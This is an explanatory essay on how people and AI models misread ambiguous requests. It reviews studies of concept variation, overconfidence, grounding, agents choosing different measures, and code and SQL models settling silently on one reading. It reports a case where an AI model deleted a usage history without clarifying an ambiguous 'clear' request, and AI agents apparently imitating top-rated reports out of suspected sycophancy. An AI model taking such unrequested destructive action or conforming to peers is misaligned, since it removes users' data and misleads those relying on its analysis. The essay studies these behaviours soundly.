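Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge which of two things was more similar to a third. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person compared 36 pairs with a single target, deciding, for example, whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every question came up twice, and each time people also guessed how many others out of 100 would agree with them.

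People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random. The researchers then sorted people into groups with a statistical model that favors few groups but also similar answers within each group. With 100 people per word, the model produced between 5 and 13 groups for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians.

To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many species turn up only once in a sample, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. In its simplest form, the method adds roughly

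f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If four groups have one member and two groups have two, there are probably about four more groups to find. Marti and colleagues concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of their meaning.

People were largely unaware of this variety. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%. They reliably guessed higher only on questions where almost everyone agreed. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, most people thought they were in the majority.

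A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

One of the published figures is hard to accept. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, and ranged from 33% to 62% for different words. They take the average to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose the first of two answers, two random people agree with probability

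p² + (1 − p)²

which is never below 50%. The 33% must therefore measure something else. This doesn't affect the finding that people's guesses barely followed the true level of agreement.

The experiment also gives little evidence about whether people can use these words successfully. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point to the same bird. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that communication may not require people to share concepts, as long as their concepts are compatible. That seems right for finches. It also describes how two conventions can coexist for years, like weeks that start on Monday and weeks that start on Sunday in an office that has no Sunday reports.

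Shared words can bring people's concepts closer together, but they don't always align people's conventions. In *Mind Melds* (Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024), students who had heard nonsense names for two kinds of shape later agreed more in how they arranged the shapes than students who had seen them without names. Yet people who share the word "week" still start it on different days.

If people also expect only two thirds of readers to share their conventions, they have good reason to check. However, people in the experiment thought about agreement because the researchers asked them about it 72 times. A manager who writes "last week" has no such prompt to consider how many people start the week on Monday.

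### Speakers overestimate how well they come across

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) compared how often speakers thought they had conveyed their meaning with how often they had. In each of 40 pairs, one person read 16 ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey a particular meaning of each. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speaker turned away after each sentence so as not to see the listener's reaction.

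The speakers thought that listeners had understood 72% of the sentences, but the true figure was 61%. Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings and heard recordings, estimated 56%. These overhearers knew as much about the meaning as the speakers did, so knowing the meaning can't fully explain the speakers' overestimate. Keysar and Henly think that speakers put too much faith in the pauses and stresses they use as hints. The listeners were no help in catching the errors, because they were just as confident when they were wrong.

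News reports made the speakers look worse than they were. According to Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, speakers who thought they had succeeded were wrong 46% of the time. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, gave the same account. But the 46% only fits the other results if it is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers believed had come across. Speakers also wrongly thought they had failed with 12% of the sentences that listeners understood. Together, these figures give

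0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.46 ≈ 0.72

which matches the speakers' overall estimate. Speakers who thought they had succeeded were therefore wrong about 25% of the time. The reporters had misread what the 46% was a percentage of, and the result was believable enough to print.

The researchers had warned the speakers in the experiment that every sentence was ambiguous, but a manager who has only ever seen scales with 10 as the best score gets no such warning. The manager's confidence may also have a different cause. Speakers overestimated themselves less often when a single word was ambiguous, as with "letter", probably because they realised that intonation couldn't help. A written "0 to 10" has no intonation either.

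Email is closer to the manager's situation. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) found in five experiments that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by email, where emotion and tone are hard to convey. Writers who mean to be sarcastic "hear" the sarcasm in their own words and find it hard to imagine reading the message without it. Something similar could happen with a scale, because a manager who writes "0 to 10" already knows what the 10 means. But the experiments studied tone, and missing a joke is a different problem from not knowing which score is best.

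*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) tested whether speakers and listeners could tell when a phrase had been understood. In the experiment, 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sat back to back while one person in each pair said 12 ambiguous phrases, each with four possible meanings. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They thought they were right 85% of the time, and the speakers thought they had been understood 70% of the time.

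In 61% of cases, both people believed they had succeeded, and in 48% of those cases they were wrong. About 29% of all attempts therefore ended in a misreading that neither side noticed. This is not an estimate for everyday requests, because the researchers chose phrases that were easy to misunderstand. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, with an average correlation of only 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers.

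The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. These listeners chose correctly 35% of the time but thought they had done so 65% of the time.

People may be most likely to misread each other when they have a lot in common. *The closeness-communication bias*, by Carter, Epley and colleagues, reports that speakers overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin speakers overestimated their understanding of Northern Jiangsu Chinese more. If conventions work the same way, a misreading could be more likely with a colleague from the next office than with a foreign client, because neither colleague would expect a difference.

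### How ten checks can miss a difference

Suppose two readings give different results in a share d of cases, and someone checks n cases chosen independently at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − d of landing on a case where the readings agree. The chance that none of the checks reveals the difference is therefore

(1 − d)ⁿ

A query for January sales that stops at the first moment of 31 January gives the wrong total for only one day in 31. If someone checks ten random days against the shop's receipts, the chance of missing the error is (30/31)¹⁰, or about 72%. They would need 22 checks for a better than even chance of finding it.

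| Difference between the readings | Share of cases affected | Missed by 10 checks | Missed by 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing the ISO week-year instead of the calendar year in 2014 | 3 days in 365 | 92% | 44% |
| Leaving out the last day of a 31-day month | 1 day in 31 | 72% | 4% |
| Starting "last week" on Sunday instead of Monday, with no Sunday reports | 1 day in 7 | 21% | less than 0.1% |

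Real checks are often less effective than this because they aren't independent. A programmer who tests a new report every day for the first two weeks of March makes 14 checks, but none of them can reveal an error that appears only on the 31st. Asking a language model the same question ten times also adds little if the model misreads it the same way each time.

### Why a reversed scale can survive

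By the same formula, a reversed scale should be easy to catch. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, reversal changes every score except 5. If the reports are spread evenly over the eleven scores, d is 10/11, so a single check has a 9% chance of missing the error.

But this assumes that the checker can recognise a wrong score. If the checker recognises one with probability r, the chance of missing the error becomes

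(1 − dr)ⁿ

With r at 5%, ten checks would miss a reversed scale 63% of the time. If the checker has no idea what the scores should be, r is 0 and extra checks make no difference.

A reversed score is still a whole number between 0 and 10, so a spreadsheet that rejects impossible values will accept it. Reversing a whole column changes an average of m to 10 − m and leaves the spread unchanged. If the average is close to 5, even the summary will look normal.

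People often delegate a rating because they haven't read the material, so they don't know what scores to expect. Researchers similarly run trials because they don't know what the result will be, and the swapped groups in the COPD trial produced a believable one. The assistant has read the reports, but it will use the same reversed scale when it checks its work.

Once a reversed scale gets past the first check, later comparisons can make it look more reliable. If the manager doesn't complain, the assistant will probably score the next reports the same way. The new scores will then be consistent with the old ones, so comparing the two months won't reveal the reversal.

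### How conversation repairs misunderstandings

People often misunderstand each other in conversation, and they usually seem to sort it out. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding. The speaker presents something, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the two continue until both believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes".

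In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Her first reply is negative evidence because it shows Alan that something has gone wrong. Clark and Brennan argue that people also look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, continued attention or a reply that makes sense as the next step.

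How easily people can do this depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan describe eight features that a medium may have. The last column of the table below extends their account of email to forms and data files.

| Feature | Face to face | Telephone | Email, form or data file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: people share the same surroundings | yes | no | no |
| Visibility: they can see each other | yes | no | no |
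| Audibility: they can hear each other | yes | yes | no |
| Cotemporality: a message arrives as the sender produces it | yes | yes | no |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | yes | yes | no |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | yes | yes | no |
| Reviewability: the receiver can go back to a message | no | no | yes |
| Revisability: the sender can change it before sending | no | no | yes |

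Someone filling in a form can't show its author that they're confused or interrupt to ask what a question means. Rereading "0 to 10 for safety" won't tell them which end is good. The missing information can be added in revision, but only if the writer notices that it's missing.

An experiment with Lego shows how much live feedback can help. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, gave one student a finished model and asked them to tell another student how to build it. In 28 pairs, the two could talk freely, and in half of these the instructor could also see the builder's blocks. In ten other pairs, the builder worked from a recording. Pairs were much slower when the instructor couldn't see the blocks, and builders made many more errors with recorded instructions, even though they could rewind the tape.

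When both people could see the blocks, builders would hold one over a possible position and the other person would often change the instruction in mid-sentence. A manager who watched the assistant give a 9 to an obviously dangerous report might react just as quickly. But the person giving instructions had the correct model on the table, and few managers have a list of correct scores. (Clark and Krych point out that professional writers seem to make themselves understood without immediate feedback, apparently through training and experience.)

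A misunderstanding is easiest to notice when it produces a strange reply. Clark and Brennan quote a Marx Brothers joke in which Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish. She knows at once that he has misunderstood. But if the assistant answers the manager's request with "I'll send them this afternoon", the reply makes sense under all 24 readings. Repeating the request doesn't help much. "Between 3 and 6, right?" confirms that the assistant heard the numbers, but not whether the range includes 3 and 6.

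Feedback can also be misunderstood. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* tells the story of Y. Bassok, who was booking a ticket when the travel agent asked for his first initial and last name. He said "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He cleared this up and spelled out his surname, B-A-S-S-O-K. The agent said OK and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

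Researchers don't know how many misunderstandings survive in ordinary conversation, because studies of repair rarely check whether people ended up with the right meaning. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites a result from a hospital where doctors finishing a shift briefed their replacements on each patient. For 60% of patients, the replacement didn't identify the information the departing doctor considered most important, yet both groups thought the handover had gone well.

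## How do AI systems fill in what a request leaves out?

Language models also have to settle whatever a request leaves open, and they often do so without telling the user. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to "clear each one up", which could mean explaining three items or deleting them. The model cleared a usage history without settling which was meant. It asked about the other two items only because it couldn't find them. (Models do sometimes ask. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of prompts that no longer said what they referred to.)

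Researchers have found that copies of a model sometimes fill in a missing detail differently and sometimes all fill it in the same way. Suppose the manager sends the same request to ten copies. If six start the week on Monday and four on Sunday, the manager can see the difference by comparing their answers. If all ten start on Monday, the manager has no sign that the request left anything open.

### How 150 agents measured "volume"

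In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same market data and the same six questions. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, here by writing and running its own programs. All 150 used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic; 100 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The data contained about seven billion trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each agent worked in isolation because some agents in trial runs had found and copied others' results.

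One question was how much trading volume had changed per year. The instructions left each agent to propose its own measure. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. All 150 estimates were statistically significant.

Both results can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price. The two figures fit together if the price rose by roughly 11% a year:

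1.061 / 0.954 ≈ 1.11

Whether agents took "volume" to mean dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance in their estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice, it spanned at most 0.25 points. Averaging the estimates would have hidden this pattern. Sixty agents counted shares, and if the other 90 all measured dollars, the average is growth of about 1.8% a year, which neither group found.

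Agents split in a similar way on a question about market efficiency. Many measured how well one price change predicts the next, which is zero when past changes are no help. Some kept the sign of this measure and others used only its size. The median trend was 1.6% a year for one group and −0.6% for the other. They disagreed about the zero point, since a value that moves from −0.2 to −0.1 has risen but is closer to zero.

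The choice of measure also depended on the model. On market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose this kind of measure, while every Opus agent chose a variance ratio instead. A user who ran only Opus would have seen no disagreement about which measure to use.

### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would agree after seeing each other's work. Two AI reviewers criticised each report and rated it from 0 to 10. The abridged instructions that Gao and Xiao print don't specify which end of the scale is best, though the word "quality" makes it easy to guess. After the reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. On volume, 41% of the agents moved towards the overall median and 40% moved away from it.

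Next, each agent read the five top-rated reports and revised its own again. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that hadn't used a variance ratio switched to it, the measure used in the top-rated reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars, so the agents still disagreed.

Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches and attributed them to imitation. They suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what others seem to think, but did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, agreement among agents that have read each other's reports is poor evidence that their reading is the best one.

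Agreement among another company's agents was even more misleading. Gao and Xiao gave the original task to OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of the 35 agents that finished it measured volume in shares. The middle half of their volume estimates covered only 1.7 points. The one agent that measured volume in dollars found growth of 5.8%, close to the Claude agents' figure. Someone who had used only Codex would probably have concluded that volume was falling and dismissed that agent's result as a mistake.

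The two companies' agents nearly agreed on questions with less room for interpretation. Both found that the gap between buying and selling prices had shrunk by about 6.2% a year.

All 150 Claude agents also chose to fit a trend line to the data. Gao and Xiao modelled their study on an earlier one of 164 human research teams, 58% of which calculated relative changes instead. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have influenced the agents. Comparing the agents' answers would not have revealed this choice, because they all made it.

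Splits like the one over volume occur with other datasets too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts on three datasets and found that separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported a hypothesis.

Two AI agents can interpret a range differently even when both ends are written down. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to use signals with a strength "in [7,50]", where the square brackets include both ends. Claude Code raised the lower end to 8, the level at which a signal counts as detected. Codex kept the lower end at 7 and recorded a signal of 7.97 as missed. Neither agent mentioned that the request could be read another way.

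### Ambiguous requirements for computer programs

A programmer might ask for a list "filtered by" a threshold. One program keeps the items above the threshold, and another keeps those at or below it, so the two results have no items in common.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use this example to introduce Orchid, a collection of 1,304 programming tasks with ambiguous descriptions. They started from two existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and had a language model rewrite each description in four ways:

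- a word with several meanings
- a sentence with several possible structures
- a phrase with several interpretations
- a missing detail

This produced 5,216 ambiguous descriptions. Experts spent more than 246 hours checking and revising 1,312 of them.

Six models then wrote five programs for each description, and the researchers ran the programs on the original tasks' tests. The share of programs that passed fell by 7.2 percentage points on average when the description was ambiguous. GPT-4's share fell the most, by 32.4 points.

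GPT-4's results skew the average fall in pass rate. On tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, its pass rate fell by 27 to 32 points for every kind of ambiguity, while the other five models never lost more than about 10. Such a uniform fall looks more like the result of a technical problem with the rewritten prompts than of four separate kinds of misreading, although Yang and colleagues don't suggest this. Without GPT-4, the average fall, calculated from their published figures, is about 4.2 points.

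They also measured how often two programs for the same description behaved differently. Five programs make ten pairs, and a pair conflicts if the two programs give different results on at least one test. If four programs agree and one differs, four of the ten pairs conflict, so the conflict rate is 40%.

| Programs compared | Tasks from | Clear description | Ambiguous description |
|---|---|---|---|
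| Five from GPT-4 | HumanEval+ | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| Five from DeepSeek-V3 | HumanEval+ | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Programs from five models | HumanEval+ | 30.6% | 36.5% |
| Programs from five models | BigCodeBench (first 164 tasks) | 51.0% | 57.3% |

Yang and colleagues advise developers to treat large differences between programs as a warning that a requirement needs clarifying. The first two rows partly support this, because ambiguity roughly doubled the conflict rate. But in the last row, where programs came from several models, about half the pairs conflicted even on clear descriptions, presumably because many of the programs had bugs. A developer who asked for clarification after every such conflict would mostly be asking about requirements that were already clear.

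Asking the models directly whether a description was ambiguous didn't work well either. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval+ descriptions that contained an ambiguous word, but only 50.8% of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. There were equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions, so it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. All six models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

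### When every program takes the same reading

Developers have often assumed that a model will give varied answers to an underspecified request. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption and found that models frequently settle on one reading and repeat it. They call this semantic collapse, and they detect it in four steps:

1. Take a task description that fits several different programs. One of these, P\*, does what the writer intended.
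2. Ask the model for a program k times, in separate runs. The usual number in the study was ten.
3. Run the programs on the same set of test inputs. Two programs P and P′ belong to the same cluster if P(x) = P′(x) for every input x in the set.
4. Count the clusters. If there is only one, the model has collapsed onto a single reading.

The collapse is benign if the programs behave like P\* and detrimental if they don't. A user who doesn't already have P\* can't tell which, because in both cases the model has written ten programs that do the same thing.

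One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "pear", the answer could be 7.5 (the largest number), 3 (the largest whole number) or "pear" (the last item in alphabetical order). Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, but the correct answer under the task's tests was the largest whole number.

By the study's definition this is a detrimental collapse, where "detrimental" means only that the model's reading differs from the writer's. Most people would probably make the same choice as Claude, but a writer who needed the largest whole number would still get the wrong result, and running the request ten times would not reveal the problem.

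Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B on the original tasks from three programming benchmarks and on underspecified versions of those tasks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini wrote ten programs that all behaved in the same wrong way.

| Benchmark | Original tasks | Underspecified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous wording | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP+, missing requirements | 11.1% | 32.3% |
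| MBPP+, contradictory requirements | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Across all three models, the rate on the original tasks was about 3% for HumanEval+, 10% to 16% for MBPP+ and 18% to 32% for LiveCodeBench. On the underspecified MBPP+ tasks, it was 23% to 55%.

LiveCodeBench has difficult competition problems, so a model can understand one and still fail to solve it. Its high rate is therefore weak evidence of misreading, especially since underspecification made no difference. Descriptions in both LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ include sample inputs and outputs, which may settle some of what the wording leaves open. MBPP+ gives the clearest evidence that an underspecified description can lead to consistent misreading.

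The assumption that Richter and Papadakis tested is partly right. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent on underspecified tasks as on the originals. But a few tasks with very varied answers can raise an average. Across ten runs, each of the three models still stuck to one reading, right or wrong, on between 50% and 73% of the underspecified MBPP+ tasks.

Some of these models might have produced another reading if the researchers had asked more times. If a share d of a model's answers takes another reading, the chance that n answers all miss it is again (1 − d)ⁿ. Ten identical answers therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only alternatives that would appear in more than about 26% of answers. Ruling out one that appears in 1% of answers takes about 300 runs. For the 378 MBPP+ tasks, that would raise the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about $13 to $391.

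### Newer models and database questions

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, found a similar tendency in newer models. They asked two of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models (Sol and Luna) to turn questions about databases into SQL queries. Each of the 204 tests had three versions of a question, one asking for reading A, one asking for reading B, and one leaving the choice open. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to add queries for other reasonable readings.

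One request was for the average rental price per day of films with each age rating. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Their daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. But the average price divided by the average rental period is $6 / 4 days, or $1.50 a day. All four models averaged the daily prices. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna mentioned that there were two ways to calculate the average, and only Sonnet 5.5 also gave the second result.

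Even when a model could answer both specific versions correctly and the prompt asked for alternatives, it often gave only one reading of the open version. Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings in 58% of these tests, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%.

Repeating the question did little to bring out both readings. Xu and colleagues chose 55 of the tests at random and had each model write five queries per test, without explanations. No model's five queries included both readings in more than 14 tests. When Sonnet 5.5 answered once per test and included an explanation, it gave both readings in 34.

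Xu and colleagues found 17 questions in BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, on which all four models agreed with each other but not with the person who wrote the reference answer. When asked "Who is the tallest superhero?", every model returned two heroes of equal height, while BIRD's query returns only one. When asked how many banned cards have a white border, every model counted 89 cards, while BIRD's query counts 258 rows, because the same card can appear in several rows.

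BIRD marks the models wrong in all 17 cases, although their readings are reasonable and often seem better than the benchmark's. If the questions really were meant to ask for one hero or a count of rows, checking with four models from two companies would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

Larger models may be better at handling what a request leaves out. In each company's pair of models, the larger one gave both readings about two to three times as often as the smaller. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) found a related difference in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, using 653 real questions that people had posted online with pictures. Rewriting the questions to state the missing information raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6%, and raised the score of GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Some of this improvement may have occurred because the rewritten questions also named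 objects and games that the models might not have recognised in the pictures.

### What matching answers can and can't show

Whether repeated answers match depends on how strongly a model prefers one reading. Suppose a request has two readings and a model chooses one of them in a share q of its answers. The chance that n independent answers all take the same reading is

qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

The table applies this to the question about trading volume, assuming that every agent that didn't count shares measured dollars.

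| Agents | Share that counted shares | Chance that ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60 of 150 | 0.6% |
| Codex | 34 of 35 | 75% |

The question is the same in both rows and leaves the same choice open. A user with ten Claude agents would almost certainly discover the choice, while a user with ten Codex agents would probably see complete agreement. Matching answers therefore show that a model has a strong preference, but not that the request was clear.

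Differing answers are more useful, but they reveal only the choices on which the models differ. Suppose all ten of the manager's assistants take 10 to mean the most dangerous report, when the manager meant the least dangerous. Six start the week on Monday and four on Sunday. The manager notices that the lists cover different days and explains when the week starts. The lists now match, but all ten still have the scale reversed.

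Richter and Papadakis saw something like this in simulated conversations. Whenever GPT-4.1 mini's programs fell into more than one cluster, the model asked a question, and another model that knew the intended program answered it. On the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, these questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%. But the share of tasks on which all the programs agreed on a wrong reading also rose, from 23.0% before any questions to 37.3% after one and 48.7% by the end. The model could ask only about differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differed in how they handled an empty list, it would ask about empty lists and miss the more serious mistake.

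### Where a model's defaults may come from

A model's default is the reading it uses when a request allows more than one. The most direct evidence of where defaults come from concerns the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined two small models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, at different stages of training. During pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, the models gave different answers to ten differently worded prompts about the current year. After developers fine-tuned them on example responses to requests, the models answered all ten prompts with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

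This suggests that a fairly small set of examples can give a model a firm default where it had none. It doesn't show that the models adopted the most common year, because 2023 was also when the fine-tuning data ended. Defaults for scales and weeks may develop in the same way, and a model trained mainly on American text may start the week on Sunday, but both ideas are conjecture.

The evidence on database questions is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the people who write benchmarks have firm conventions. Almost all treat "between" as including both ends, but they differ on ties. When a question asks for the largest or smallest item, BIRD's queries return a single row more than 90% of the time, while those from two older datasets do so in 21 of 247 cases. A model could easily learn these conventions from published examples.

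In 61 of Xu and colleagues' own tests, which involved ties or counting, the models usually followed the benchmark's convention. When a model's main answer matched one of the two readings, it matched the conventional one 76% to 91% of the time. But the conventional reading also needed the simpler query, so a bias toward simpler queries may explain this result. On BIRD's real questions about ties and counting, 90 answers matched the alternative reading and 37 matched BIRD's, so imitation of benchmarks can't fully explain which reading the models choose.

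Instructions and product settings can also change a default. Bertran and colleagues found that giving an AI analyst a different persona shifted its conclusions from the same data and hypothesis. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that models read "some" and "or" more literally when they use a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. In everyday English, "some of the reports are late" suggests that others are on time, but read literally, it is also true if every report is late. A company that switches thinking on for all its users may therefore unintentionally change how its assistant understands them. Users rarely see these settings and may not see the instructions that a company adds to their requests.

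A default can also change when a company updates its model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) checked whether models met 60 plausible requirements, across three tasks, when the prompt left them out. The models often did, but not consistently, and an update was more likely to stop them meeting an unstated requirement than a stated one. A manager whose assistant has always treated 10 as the safest score could send the same request after an update and get scores where 10 means the least safe.

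## Does writing the convention down prevent the misreading?

The manager could guard against a change like that by stating in every request that 10 is the safest score. But a written definition helps only if the reader sees it and applies it, and in experiments both people and language models often don't.

### What a full definition contains

A full definition of a rating task covers:

- what to measure, and in what unit
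- what each end of the scale means, and what 0 means if it isn't an end
- descriptions of a few values in between
- which ends of a range count
- the dates of the period, the time zone and, for a request that will recur, the day the week starts
- what to do with missing information and borderline cases

Suppose the manager is writing on Wednesday 9 December 2026. The request could become:

> Score every report of an incident that happened from Monday 30 November to Sunday 6 December 2026, including both days, in London time. Judge how safe people were during the incident, not how well staff handled it. Use whole numbers. Give 10 if nobody could have been hurt, 5 if someone could have needed hospital treatment and 0 if someone could have died. Send me the reports that score 3, 4, 5 or 6. If you can't decide between two scores, give both, and send the report if either is in that range. List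 separately any report that doesn't contain enough information to score.

The new version leaves only one of the original 24 readings. The dates rule out two of the three meanings of "last week", which leaves eight. The descriptions of 0 and 10 fix the direction of the scale, which leaves four, and the list of scores rules out three of those. The new version also settles whether to use whole numbers and what "safety" refers to.

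Listing the scores is safer than writing "from 3 to 6", because the reader doesn't have to know whether the range includes 3 and 6. Without the sentence about undecided scores, an assistant torn between 2 and 3 might choose 2, and the manager would never learn that the report had nearly qualified.

The request is now more than five times as long, so the assistant has more to overlook.

### "Very likely" in climate reports

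The best evidence on how people use written definitions comes from research on the IPCC's climate reports. The IPCC describes probabilities in words and publishes a table of what the words mean. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers follow the table. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second group saw the IPCC's table first and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence, one with the IPCC's own ranges and the other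 with narrower ones.

The table below shows the median estimates. The first two groups are combined in one column and the last two in the other.

| Term | IPCC definition | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

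Without numbers in the sentence, the volunteers' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Budescu and colleagues doubt that any of the scientists had such a low figure in mind.

Access to the table helped a little. Without it, 6.1% of the ranges people gave fell entirely within the official range, compared with 13.5% with it, excluding one term that the table didn't list. Putting numbers beside the words helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

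Many people who saw "very unlikely" next to a figure of 10% or less still gave a higher figure. Some of the sentences may have confused them. The researchers had rewritten four sentences to get enough examples of the low terms, and some became double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, so double negatives probably don't explain most of the errors.

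A much larger study found the same pattern. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. When the definitions were behind a link, an average of 27% of answers agreed with them, compared with 40% when the numbers were in the sentence. These averages come from Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, who also report that people followed the link only one time in eight.

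Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the probability words that American intelligence agencies use. They measured how far a reader's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = length that both ranges share / length that the two ranges cover together

If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw no numbers and 66% for people who saw the range in brackets after the word. A link to the table and a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word made little difference. In a pilot test, only 4 of 12 people noticed the box.

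Another approach is to change the definition to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built new definitions from the numbers that people already attach to each word. Budescu reports that in samples from Australia and Britain, about 40% of readers' answers agreed with the new definitions and 26% agreed with the IPCC's. Part of this gain comes from widening the IPCC's narrow ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", since a wider range contains more answers. A wider range also tells readers less, because "very likely" would no longer guarantee a probability above 90%.

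### What models mean by "likely"

The headline of a February 2026 *Fortune* article, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), included the claim that chatbots "mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%". The article summarised a study that had recently appeared in a journal. In an earlier version, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) asked models to put a probability on 17 words and phrases and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17, including "likely", where the medians were 15 points apart. The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

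All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, although the headline refers to chatbots in general. More recent models come closer to human usage. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar, usually slightly higher, probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human figure is an average of people who take "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others who take it to mean about 50%.

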